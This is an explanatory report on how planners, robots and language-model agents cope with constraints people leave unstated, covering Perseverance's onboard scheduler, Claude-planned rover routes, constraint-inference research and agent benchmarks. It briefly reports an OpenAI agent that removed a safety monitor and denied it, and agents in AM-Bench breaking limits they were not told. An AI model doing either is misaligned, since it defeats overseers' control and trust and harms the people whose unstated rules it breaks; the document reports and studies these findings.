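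Hazelrig's team found that operators expected the planner to minimise heating and time awake, and were surprised by how "dumb" it was. About nine times out of ten, the planner starts an activity as early as operators allow, even if waiting would save energy. An engineer making the schedule by hand might wait without being asked. The team trained operators to expect early starts and built a ground tool that adjusts the permitted times to save energy.

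### The limits around the planner

Gaines explains that the planner can't change communication sessions and that it operates instruments only by starting sequences the team has written, as the old master sequence did. The rover also keeps the fault protection that guards against human command errors. The operators therefore still control what happens within each activity, while the planner determines when the activity happens and whether there is room for it.

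Even so, the planner can satisfy a limit in a way the operators don't like. The battery charges while the rover sleeps, and its maximum charge is set at 99.999 percent. In *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, Waldram (2025) reports that the planner avoids exceeding this maximum by keeping the rover's computer on. The rover could have sent the excess power through resistors instead, which would have drained the battery less, but the limit didn't specify how to prevent overcharging.

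Turning the sample-handling arm's heater on or off puts extra load on the arm, which can upset its force measurements, trip fault protection or damage hardware. To avoid this, operators sometimes have to force the rover to stay awake between activities when the planner would otherwise let it sleep to save energy.

Flexible schedules are also harder to check against flight rules. When Perseverance landed, software checked about 60 of its roughly 800 rules, and people did most of the remaining work by hand. A person can compare a rule with one timetable, but five activities with no set order can be arranged in 120 ways. Fixing the order of three of them reduces this to 20.

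The team originally planned to simulate as many outcomes as possible before approving a plan. Hazelrig and colleagues describe a simpler approach, in which the team simulates the most likely outcome and relies on constraints to keep the others close to it. The team also doesn't allow a plan to branch into fundamentally different activities, so operators who planned a drive won't find out the next morning that the rover drilled a rock instead. These restrictions make approval manageable, but they give the rover less freedom than its software could support.

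### Getting people to state what they want

Hazelrig's team believed that the users already knew what they wanted, and that "the trick is to get them to be upfront about it". Scientists and engineers therefore practised entering constraints while the rover still followed a fixed schedule, so that they could discover any they had left out before the onboard planner took over.

This worked best for wishes that people could recognise once someone asked, but it didn't always reveal how strict those wishes were. When the ground software combined several time windows, it originally kept only the times they all shared, so windows of 10:00 to 12:00 and 11:30 to 13:00 would leave just 11:30 to 12:00. The developers feared that anything looser would break promises to the scientists and make them distrust the planner. But the teams, who had entered the windows as constraints, were willing to treat the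 edges as preferences. They found the rule "draconian" and accepted a looser method that should work 99 percent of the time.

Perseverance's planner can also represent a preferred time within a permitted window, a feature MAPGEN's developers had wanted. But Waldram lists it among the features the mission will not use, because its value to operators did not justify the effort of testing and supporting it. A scientist who would rather observe at noon can narrow the permitted window, but this makes the planner more likely to drop the observation.

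An optional movie of dust devils ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them, which delighted a scientist. The planner had no preferred time to work with, so the improvement was probably luck. It could also move an observation to a worse time without breaking any constraint.

The team also uses a trick like MAPGEN's "phantom action". If an activity needs heating but has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, an unexpectedly cold morning could delay it until the planner has to drop it. For such activities, the planning software adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes up and begins heating sooner (Chien 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). Anyone studying the plans later would need to know that no scientist requested the helper.

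### Building trust and explaining schedules

The planner's first test on Mars lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved no mechanisms. A later test covered a whole sol of real work. When regular use began, the ground software added constraints to every plan to keep activities in order and limit how far they could shift. The operators removed these constraints gradually, after they saw how the planner behaved. More than 150 staff took a training course, and for about six months a specialist was on each shift to explain the planner. Connell and colleagues say that gaining agreement and trust was often harder than developing the software.

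Users now have several ways to understand a schedule. Copilot, a planning program on the ground, uses the same basic method as the rover to show how the day will probably go. If an activity doesn't fit, Crosscheck shows the steps Copilot took and why it didn't fit. The team then runs the plan through SSim, a simulator based on the rover's flight software. After the rover sends back data, a dashboard shows how its schedule changed during the day, and another program produces a copy of the original plan with the actual times of everything that happened.

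The predictions can still be wrong because the simulator uses predicted temperatures and battery charge, while the rover uses measured values. Hazelrig's team also had three power models that it had not reconciled. When operators could not see these differences, the rover sometimes seemed to violate the laws of physics.

A scientist reviewing the predicted schedule before approval may still notice a missing constraint, as scientists could at MAPGEN's daily approval meeting. However, the rover may later follow a schedule that nobody saw.

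### Results on Mars

A later talk also called *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reported that the planner had run more than 400 plans covering over 700 sols by December 2025. The planner revised its schedule about 16 times a day. It was still in use in October 2026, when *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reported that it had significantly reduced the rover's idle time.

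In its first year, the planner added nearly 800 metres of driving, including 75 metres on a single drive, by using time and energy that would otherwise have been wasted. An informal analysis of more than 300 later sols found that 96 percent of optional activities ran successfully. These added about 7.7 percent to the activities the team had planned directly. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) puts the overall gain in science productivity at more than 10 percent.

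Before the planner entered service, Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that it could cut energy use by up to 20 percent and complete some science campaigns in 25 percent fewer sols. The later figures show that the rover could do more once operators gave it permitted ranges instead of exact times, but they measure different things from the estimate, so they neither confirm nor contradict it.

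Waldram counted 25 anomaly reports related to the new system by early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Six concerned activities that failed, and some others came from wrongly encoded rules about which activities could run together. The team found far more problems on the ground than on Mars, and none made the team abandon the planner. It has gone back to the old method only in special circumstances, such as software updates and the period when the Sun interrupts communication with Mars.

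This is strong evidence that operators can work with an onboard planner for years. It is weaker evidence of how well the planner's constraints cover what people want, because an observation made at a mediocre time might not surprise anyone enough for them to file an anomaly report.

### Predicting outcomes on more distant missions

Perseverance's team can usually correct a disappointing plan within a few days. A spacecraft flying past one of Neptune's moons may have only hours to observe it, and its operators would learn too late that they had left something out. Castano and colleagues examined the tools that such a mission would need and found several gaps:

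| What people need to do | What existing tools and practices offer | What the study proposed |
|---|---|---|
| State goals, priorities and conditions | Tools for specifying command sequences | An editor for networks of linked tasks |
| Define what would count as success | Measures that are mostly informal | A record linking each scientific question to the amount and quality of data needed |
| See what the spacecraft might do | Simulations with little variation | Many simulations with different conditions, grouped by outcome |
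| Understand what it did and why | Checks that a sequence ran as expected | A reconstruction of the plan, compared with the most similar simulations |

In this design, scientists enter their goals and then revise them repeatedly as the software predicts the results and suggests changes. Engineers specify how much conditions might vary, such as how long a task takes or how many interesting features the spacecraft finds. The software then simulates the plan many times with values drawn from those ranges. If the spacecraft captures images of a moon in 700 of 1,000 runs, scientists can decide whether a 70 percent chance is enough or the images need a higher priority.

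Rare outcomes may not appear even in a large set of simulations. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never appearing in 1,000 runs. The proposed tool groups plans by the goals they achieve and by anomalies, so it could also put a plan that met every goal in an unacceptable way in the same group as good plans. The Remote Agent's plan to switch the camera off between pictures would have counted as a success by this measure. Operators would need to read some individual plans as well as the summary.

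JPL tested the design in a simulation lasting several days, in which spacecraft operators used mock-ups of the tools to manage an imaginary tour of Neptune and its moon Triton. Early studies had shown that operators benefited from having an "autonomy engineer" who could explain the planner to the others. Castano and colleagues concluded that operators could command the spacecraft effectively and interpret its decisions with confidence. But a test with mock-ups could not show whether finished tools would work under pressure on a real mission, or how many unstated constraints the process would reveal.

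### Rover routes planned by a language model

Perseverance's planner schedules drives, but human drivers decide where the rover should go. They choose waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover's navigation software can plan its own route between them. The drivers can also mark keep-out zones, which the software must avoid along with the obstacles it detects. According to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the rover had covered about 32 of its 42 kilometres in this mode by December 2025.

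Drivers also have to judge when they can relax a usual limit. In late 2024, Perseverance was crossing ground so featureless that visual odometry kept failing, and the failures ended two drives. For the next drive, the team turned off the limit on failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. Opportunity's drivers had checked about every five metres after Purgatory, but Perseverance's team accepted a longer gap because it knew that the ground was firm and that the rover was designed to free itself even after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress.

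For the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL had Anthropic's Claude choose the waypoints. JPL says the model analysed high-resolution pictures from orbit and ground-slope data, identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then produced a continuous route with waypoints. Anthropic adds that engineers had also given Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's specialised markup language.

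After the simulation and the small changes described earlier, Perseverance drove 456 metres over the two days. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time needed to plan a route.

The drives show that a language model can turn a general request and a large amount of background material into a usable route on Mars. They are weaker evidence that the material contained every constraint the drivers cared about, because the drivers reviewed the route and could add anything missing. Neither organisation has published Claude's instructions or a comparison with routes that drivers planned independently for the same ground. Such a comparison could show whether the drivers would have rejected any of Claude's choices and whether a written rule covered their objections.

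*Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, August 2026) reported that NASA was testing an AI tool to prepare the rover's routes, which suggests that AI route planning was not yet routine.

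## Methods that infer unstated constraints

Perseverance's drivers could correct Claude's route because they knew things about driving on Mars that may never have been written down. Software can try to learn such things from people's demonstrations of a task, the state in which they have left the world, their corrections to a proposed plan, or their answers to questions. Each kind of evidence can have several explanations, and choosing among them is most of the difficulty.

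### Learning from what experts avoid

Inverse constraint learning uses an expert's demonstrations to infer the limits the expert obeyed while pursuing a known goal, such as reaching a place by a short route. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) contrasts this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal that would explain the expert's behaviour.

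*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) treats a path as unsafe if the expert could have taken it and it was more efficient than the one the expert chose. If a driver goes around a field when driving straight across would be shorter, something in the field is probably off limits. But many constraints could explain the same detour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) introduced a way to rank them by probability.

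Their model assumes that people usually choose good paths but not always the best one. If a path earns reward *R*, its probability is

*P*(path) = *e*^*R* / *Z* if the path is allowed, and 0 if it is forbidden.

*Z* is the sum of *e*^*R* over all the allowed paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Forbidding a path removes its term from *Z*, so every remaining path becomes more probable. The constraint that best explains the demonstrations is therefore the one that rules out the paths with the highest total probability without ruling out any that a demonstrator took.

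Suppose three routes, A, B and C, are equally good, and five demonstrators all use B or C. Each demonstrator's choice has a probability of 1/3 if all three routes are allowed and 1/2 if A is forbidden. The five choices together are therefore (3/2)⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely if A is forbidden.

The probability that A is forbidden differs from this figure because it also depends on what the learner believed beforehand. It rises to 88 percent if the learner started from even odds, and to 46 percent if only one route in ten is normally forbidden.

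The result also depends on how attractive A is. If A's reward were higher than the others' by 2, the factor would be about 2,300, because five people would be very unlikely to all avoid such a good shortcut by chance. If it were lower by 2, the factor would be only 1.4. Inverse constraint learning is therefore good at finding limits that make the expert give up reward, but poor at finding limits on actions nobody wanted to take anyway.

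A learner that may forbid anything will forbid too much. If all five demonstrators had used B, forbidding both A and C would make the data 3⁵, or 243, times likelier than forbidding nothing. With unrestricted choice, the best-scoring answer is always to ban everything the demonstrators didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time:

1. Calculate how often someone with no hidden constraints would enter each place, make each move or meet each feature of the environment.
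2. Discard every candidate constraint that a demonstrator violated.
3. Add the candidate that rules out the largest share of the expected paths.
4. Recalculate, and stop when another constraint would barely improve the match with the demonstrations.

In a test on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the constraints the method found were real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, the method matched the data closely but inferred many constraints that didn't exist.

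They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor. The method located the obstacle but also marked three clear squares as forbidden.

### Why nobody took route A

Even a correct calculation shows only that people avoid A. They could have at least four reasons, which would lead to different behaviour if B and C were closed:

| Why nobody used A | What people would do if B and C were closed | What a new planner should do |
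|---|---|---|
| A is unsafe | Stay where they are | Never use A |
| They dislike A | Use A reluctantly | Use A when the alternatives are worse |
| Nobody has tested A | Test A, then decide | Request a test |
| They don't know A well | Use A once someone shows it to them | Suggest A |

The five demonstrations are equally probable under all four explanations, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct. The learner needs to ask people or observe them in a situation where the explanations predict different choices.

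Past command sequences are also ambiguous evidence of what operators want. Teams reuse validated sequences to avoid new testbed runs, so a command may be missing from the record because it is dangerous or because nobody had a good enough reason to test it. Some regularities, such as MAPGEN's arbitrary orderings, come from the planning software rather than the operators.

Reused sequences also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The factor of 7.6 assumes five independent choices. If a team copied four of its five sequences from the first, the record contains only one independent choice, and the factor falls to 1.5.

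Waivers cause the opposite error because Scobee and Sastry's method requires every demonstration to respect a constraint. One approved exception in the record would stop it from learning the rule. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) instead have people rank groups of demonstrations, which allows for violations of different severity. A mission could rank its waived sequences below its ordinary ones, though someone would have to label which sequences were waived.

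Demonstrations can also have several explanations in ordinary settings. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) presents a benchmark of 5,000 cases for simulated household robots, based on 290 preferences, such as cleaning a surface before putting things on it. In each case, the robot gets three demonstrations and then a vague instruction in a new scene. The demonstrations contain more than one pattern, so the robot has to work out which one matters for the new instruction.

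### Constraints that depend on the vehicle

A learned constraint can reflect the expert's vehicle as well as the danger. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the learner recovers the set of situations from which the expert's vehicle can no longer avoid failure, rather than the smaller set of failures themselves, such as hitting a tree. A safe expert never enters either set, so the learner can't distinguish them using safe demonstrations alone.

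Suppose a car that can only brake is travelling towards a tree at 20 metres per second. If it slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop. With brakes twice as strong, it would need 20. A constraint learned from watching the first car would keep the second 20 metres further from the tree than necessary, and nothing in it would distinguish the space the tree occupies from the distance the first car needed to brake.

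Qadri and colleagues confirmed this with about 200 demonstrations from each of two simulated cars, one more agile than the other. The less agile car's demonstrations produced a larger forbidden area around the same obstacle. They suggest learning from several vehicles and keeping only the area that all of them avoid.

Perseverance's drivers could check for slip less often than Opportunity's, partly because engineers had designed Perseverance to free itself. A limit learned from Opportunity's drives would have been stricter than Perseverance needed, because it would have reflected the older rover's weakness. When a rule is written down with its rationale, engineers can recalculate the limit for a new vehicle.

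### Results from 2026

Later methods use neural networks to learn constraints in settings too complex to represent as a grid. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) tested several of these methods on four simulated tasks. People used a keyboard to give 40 demonstrations of each task and never violated a constraint.

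In one task, a small robot has to reach a goal among hazards. Two established methods, ICRL and VICRL, each had an average violation score of about 63. An agent trained with no safety information scored 49, but it used a different learning algorithm, so its lower score doesn't show that the learned constraints increased violations. Unconstrained agents trained with the algorithm PPO scored 57 and 61, so the constraints may have made little difference. With other settings, ICRL scored 43, but its results varied widely and its reward on the task was negative.

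Papadopoulos and Vouros's own method, SafeQIL, lowers the estimated value of situations that look unlike the demonstrations and rewards the agent for returning to familiar ones, without trying to list the constraints. It reduced the violation score to 34, but the task reward fell from 27 to 5. The human demonstrators earned 11 with no violations. On a task whose only constraint was a boundary, the violation score was 5 for VICRL, 29 for SafeQIL and 392 for the unconstrained agent. The methods seem to work much better with one simple limit than with many scattered hazards.

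*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) reports stronger results using only safe demonstrations. Their software first learns how the robot moves. It then makes small changes to the expert's actions and predicts the outcome of each. If a change would have earned more reward than the expert did, the software treats that outcome as probably forbidden, since a perfect expert would otherwise have made the change.

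In four simulated mazes, the area the software marked as forbidden overlapped the true forbidden area by an average of 0.71 (the area both shared, divided by the area either covered), against 0.43 for the best earlier method tested. On five tasks with simulated walking and running robots, violations fell by 35 to 97 percent compared with the earlier method, but some remained on every task. In the best case, they dropped from 88 to 3 in every 1,000 steps.

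The method needs a known reward and an accurate prediction of what would have happened. It also assumes that the expert overlooked nothing. If an operator never thought of a better plan, the software will infer that the plan is forbidden.

The task is much easier when the learner knows the form of the constraint and has to find only a number. From one demonstration by a simulated running robot, Zhang and colleagues estimated that a boundary was at −2.98, when it was actually at −3. For another robot they got −2.05 instead of −3, apparently because its demonstration was further from optimal. Many flight rules have a simple form, such as a minimum gap between two commands, so software might be able to learn the number from past sequences. But it would find the right number only if operators had sometimes worked up to the limit. If the rule requires 90 seconds and cautious operators always left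 120, the software would infer 120.

### Inference from the state of the world

People also leave evidence in their surroundings of what they want. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) give the example of Alice, who tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is unbroken even though Alice has been walking around the room. If she hadn't cared about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot should go round it.

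For each set of preferences Alice might have, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the ways she could have acted that would leave the room as the robot found it. It then weights each total by how plausible those preferences were beforehand and chooses the set with the highest result.

Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would have a 50% chance of knocking it over each time they walked across the room, and someone who did care would never knock it over. After one walk, an intact vase is twice as likely if Alice cares. After five walks, it is 32 times (2⁵) as likely. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how long she has been there and how often she could have broken the vase.

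Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in five small simulated environments. In one, a toy train ran around a track. A simpler robot, designed to avoid changing anything, immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. Their algorithm left the train alone because it could infer from the unbroken train that Alice wanted it intact, but could infer nothing about her wishes from its motion. In another test, a battery was missing and the train was still running, so the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and used the remaining battery to keep it going.

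The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because she might have had to walk past it.

These tests relied on a complete model of how each small world worked and on features the researchers chose by hand. The method also assumes that people are responsible for what the robot finds. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but didn't put it there. For the same reason, a rover could learn nothing about its operators' wishes from the sand on Mars.

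A spacecraft's settings are more promising, since operators chose many of them, but looking at them at only one moment can be misleading. For example, software that examined Earth Observing-1 while its Sun monitor was off for a manoeuvre might infer that the operators always wanted the monitor off.

### Corrections and choices between plans

When someone corrects a plan, they show that they prefer the new version to the old one. Statistical methods turn many such choices into a score for plans. In a common model, the probability that a person chooses plan *a* over plan *b* is

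*P*(*a* over *b*) = Φ((*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*)) / *σ*)

*V* is the score, *σ* measures how inconsistent the person is, and Φ converts the difference in scores into a probability using the normal distribution. If two plans have equal scores, the person is equally likely to choose either. If one scores higher by *σ*, the person chooses it about 84 percent of the time, and if it scores higher by 2*σ*, about 98 percent.

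Suppose a plan scores one point for each observation and loses *w* points each time the camera switches off. An operator prefers four observations with no switch-offs to five observations with three. If the operator is perfectly consistent, 4 must be more than 5 − 3*w*, so *w* must be more than 1/3. The operator then accepts one switch-off to gain a fifth observation, so *w* must be less than 1. With *σ* at 0.5, these two choices have a combined probability of about 75 percent if *w* is 0.6 and about 2 percent if *w* is zero, so the software would choose a weight near 0.6.

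If the operator had refused even one switch-off, the software could have inferred only that *w* was more than 1. It would have had to offer more and more observations in exchange for a switch-off to tell a strong preference from a constraint. If the programmers had left switch-offs out of the score, the software could not have inferred that they mattered from any number of choices.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, applied this model to 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it moved objects. The study used both how people changed the arm's movement and when they stepped in. Comparing the corrected and planned movements step by step worked well for inferring where the person wanted the object, and was much more accurate than comparing the two movements as a whole.

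The timing was better for predicting interventions. Wang and Fitzgerald assumed that the person thought the arm's behaviour was getting steadily worse until they stopped it. A model trained on this assumption predicted the time left before an intervention with an average error of about a second. Combining both kinds of evidence worked well on both tasks, including for people whose corrections the software had never seen. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned scores to control a robot, so they haven't shown that people would need to correct it less often.

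Corrections can be as ambiguous as the edits rover planners made in MAPGEN. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) describe someone pulling a robot arm away from a laptop. The pull also moves the arm away from the edge of the table and changes its posture, and any of these changes could have been the reason for it. When a cup stood beside the laptop, none of the four models they tested could learn from such corrections that only the laptop mattered.

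The researchers then kept the robot's movement fixed and moved the laptop until the movement was acceptable. One model learned roughly the right area to avoid, two marked too large an area, and the fourth still failed to connect the problem with the laptop. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would do this well.

Mission teams could borrow the idea without any machine learning. When an operator rejects a plan, a colleague could keep the plan the same, change the circumstances, and ask, for example, whether three camera switch-offs would be acceptable if the camera stayed warm. If so, the objection is about temperature, and the team can write a rule about temperature instead of banning switch-offs.

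### When a question is worth its cost

Asking people can resolve what observation leaves unclear. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (2024) describes a robot that repeatedly questions its user and stores the answers as preferences for its planner. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), a language model first estimates the preference behind a change in someone's behaviour, and the system asks the person when the estimate is uncertain. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) requests demonstrations instead of answers, because learning from whatever demonstrations are available may require a great many. Its tests included a real robot arm.

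Questions take people's time, so software needs a way to decide when to ask. The value of a question is how much better the expected result is when the software acts with the answer than without it, so a question has no value if no possible answer would change the action.

In the three-route example, suppose the learner started from even odds and now estimates an 88 percent chance that A is forbidden. Taking A would save an hour, but would be disastrous if A is forbidden, so the learner avoids it unless it can ask. If it asks, there is a 12 percent chance that it learns A is allowed and saves the hour. An answer would therefore save about seven minutes on average, so asking makes sense only if it takes less time than that. If the answer also applied to 20 later drives of the same kind, it would save more than two hours on average.

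A question can be worth asking even when the learner is nearly certain of the answer. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that an action is allowed and will save an hour, but a mistake would lose 50 hours. Going ahead saves time on average, but asking first removes an expected loss of half an hour.

These calculations assume that the software has already identified the possibility it is asking about. The Remote Agent's operators could have immediately answered whether the camera could be switched off between pictures, but nobody thought to ask them. People can also answer hypothetical questions wrongly, as the Apollo flight controllers did when they called continuous telemetry mandatory. A question about a specific plan is more likely to get a reliable answer, and the plan can suggest questions that nobody would otherwise have thought of.

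### How far the methods have reached spacecraft

Tests of these methods have used grids, mazes, simulated robots and vehicles, people walking across a floor, and robot arms, but not spacecraft operations. In recent work on spacecraft planning, people generally state the constraints themselves. *OrbitTAMP* (2026) plans how one spacecraft approaches another, using hard limits that operators specify, such as a fuel budget or a keep-out zone, and their ranking of the qualities they want in a trajectory. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Evolutionary Policy Optimization for Preference-Adjustable Heterogeneous Agile Earth Observation Satellite* (2026) represents preferences in satellite scheduling as weights that users can adjust.

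Software trained by trial and error may not obey a constraint, even one it has inferred perfectly. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a review, explains that a common training method limits violations only on average, so individual runs may still break the rule. An operator with one spacecraft would therefore want a separate check on every plan.

Flight rules would also be harder to learn than most of the constraints in these tests. A wall in a maze stays in the same place, but whether a command is safe often depends on what happened earlier, such as how long ago a pump started. Scobee and Sastry left such constraints to future work. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018), on learning from expert schedulers, concludes that reinforcement learning is poorly suited to the way scheduled tasks depend on each other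 in time. Engineers could add the time since the pump started as an input, but they would first have to suspect that it mattered.

Missions already have the records needed to test these methods fairly. A team could remove a known rule from its library, give the software years of old sequences and plan edits, and see whether it finds the rule and how many false rules it also proposes.

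## Unstated constraints in the work of language-model agents

A language-model agent is an AI system built on a large language model that uses software tools to complete tasks. Its user might ask it to fix a bug, tidy a shared folder or answer a week of customer emails, often in one sentence. That sentence leaves out most of the conditions the user would insist on, so the agent has to get them from somewhere else. Few agents on Earth have years of command sequences to learn them from.

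### How constraints reach an agent

| Where the constraint is | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company that builds the model | Stop when a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible |
| Behaviour specification | The same company, in a public document | Ask when an instruction is unclear |
| System instructions | The developer whose product uses the model | Discuss only this shop's orders |
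| Project instruction file | The people who maintain a project | Run the tests with this command |
| Request | The user | Don't change the public web page |
| Permissions | The developer or user, in software | Block deletions outside the project folder |

All of these except permissions work by influencing what the model chooses to do. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Anthropic describes altering ordinary training tasks so that a legitimate obstacle blocks them, then rewarding the model only if it accepts failure and leaves the obstacle alone.

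Software can enforce permissions regardless of what the model chooses to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a separate classifier checks each proposed action that the user hasn't already allowed. If a rule prohibits the action, the software blocks it and gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else. After three blocked actions in a row, the software prompts the user to decide whether to approve the action.

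### OpenAI's Model Spec

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. In the version published in October 2025, OpenAI listed misunderstood tasks as a risk and told the model to work out which actions depended on its assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025).

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

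*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from new text in the spec that warns about two opposite failures. One is following instructions only literally, which fails in cases users did not anticipate. The other is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces the person's judgement with the model's. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision.

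The space shuttle's good sense rule also required judgement beyond the written limits, but one person reported the hazard and another decided whether to stop. An agent working alone has to both notice the problem and decide whether it is serious enough to interrupt somebody.

Mowshowitz thinks many of the Spec's new examples teach little about difficult cases because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once. He also regrets that OpenAI moved the principle of controlling side effects to a level that users can override. A related instruction remains at the highest level and requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

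The Spec is good evidence of what OpenAI wants but not of what its models do. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Project instruction files

A company's specification can't cover the details of every project, so developers write their own. Many software projects now include a text file, often named AGENTS.md, that coding agents read before they start work. Three lines from an invented file correspond to the kinds of flight rule described earlier:

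- "The test machine has 8 GB of memory, so run at most four tests at once." (a physical limit)
- "Restart the cache after changing a price, because it doesn't notice the change." (a workaround)
- "Don't alter the staging database on weekdays, because the sales team uses it for demonstrations." (a way of working)

An agent could discover the memory limit by inspecting the machine and might find the fault in the cache by testing it. But it could learn about the sales team only from a person or from something a person had written.

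*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 projects. About 70 percent of the files covered implementation details, 68 percent covered the software's architecture, and 62 percent covered build and run commands. Only 14.5 percent covered security. Developers maintained the files much as they maintain configuration code, through frequent small additions.

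These files don't seem to make agents much better at finishing tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) tested coding agents on established benchmark tasks with files written by a language model, and on a new set of problems from projects whose developers had written their own files. Neither kind of file generally improved the success rate, and on average the files raised the cost of running the agent by more than 20 percent. The agents followed the instructions well. Project overviews didn't help, although model providers recommend them, but the files were useful for specifying nonstandard practices.

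*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness from context files in three Python projects. The sample was too small to rule out a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. With one way of supplying the files, though, the agents wasted fewer runs of the full test suite.

These results are a poor measure of the files' value as a constraint library. Both studies counted a task as successful if the resulting code was correct, but an agent could produce correct code and still disrupt a sales demonstration. Picture quality would likewise be the wrong test of the rule against driving a rover with its arm out.

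### What agents do when a limit is missing

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether agents finished the work and whether they respected its limits. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory or writing a report from access logs. Each task had a complete version and six others, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's tools and information), for a total of 20,160 runs.

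The researchers always scored a run against the complete version, including any limits they had withheld from the agent:

| Version of the task | Finished the task | Respected every limit | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

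The agents almost always respected the limits when the instructions stated them. When the instructions omitted the limits, the agents finished just as many tasks but broke at least one limit in every finished run, and only a few unfinished runs respected them all.

A score of exactly zero in 2,880 runs is weak evidence about the agents' common sense, because the researchers deliberately supplied tools that reached protected information or acted outside the limits, and some of the missing rules may have been impossible to guess. Testing people on the same tasks would have shown how many of the limits a sensible newcomer could infer.

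*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) comes closer to testing inference, because an agent can discover each hidden requirement by looking around. It contains 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone. In one, a user asks the agent to connect a colleague's wireless earphones so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The agent can see in the phone's settings that the sound is in stereo and strongly weighted towards the right ear, so it has to combine the channels and centre the balance. It then has to restart the podcast, because changing the sound setting pauses it.

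The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the scenarios and an average of 72.7 percent of the requirements per scenario. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly failed runs and found that agents often acted without checking things like the calendar, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary.

The scenarios were harder than ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only those that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed. The agents also could not ask the user anything. Much stronger models have come out since, so the scores no longer reflect what agents can do.

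A high score on such a test can also be misleading. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, asked language models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. But a model that always recommended driving would answer correctly without inferring that the car has to be there. They therefore wrote pairs of questions that differed only in whether the hidden constraint applied, and checked whether the answer changed.

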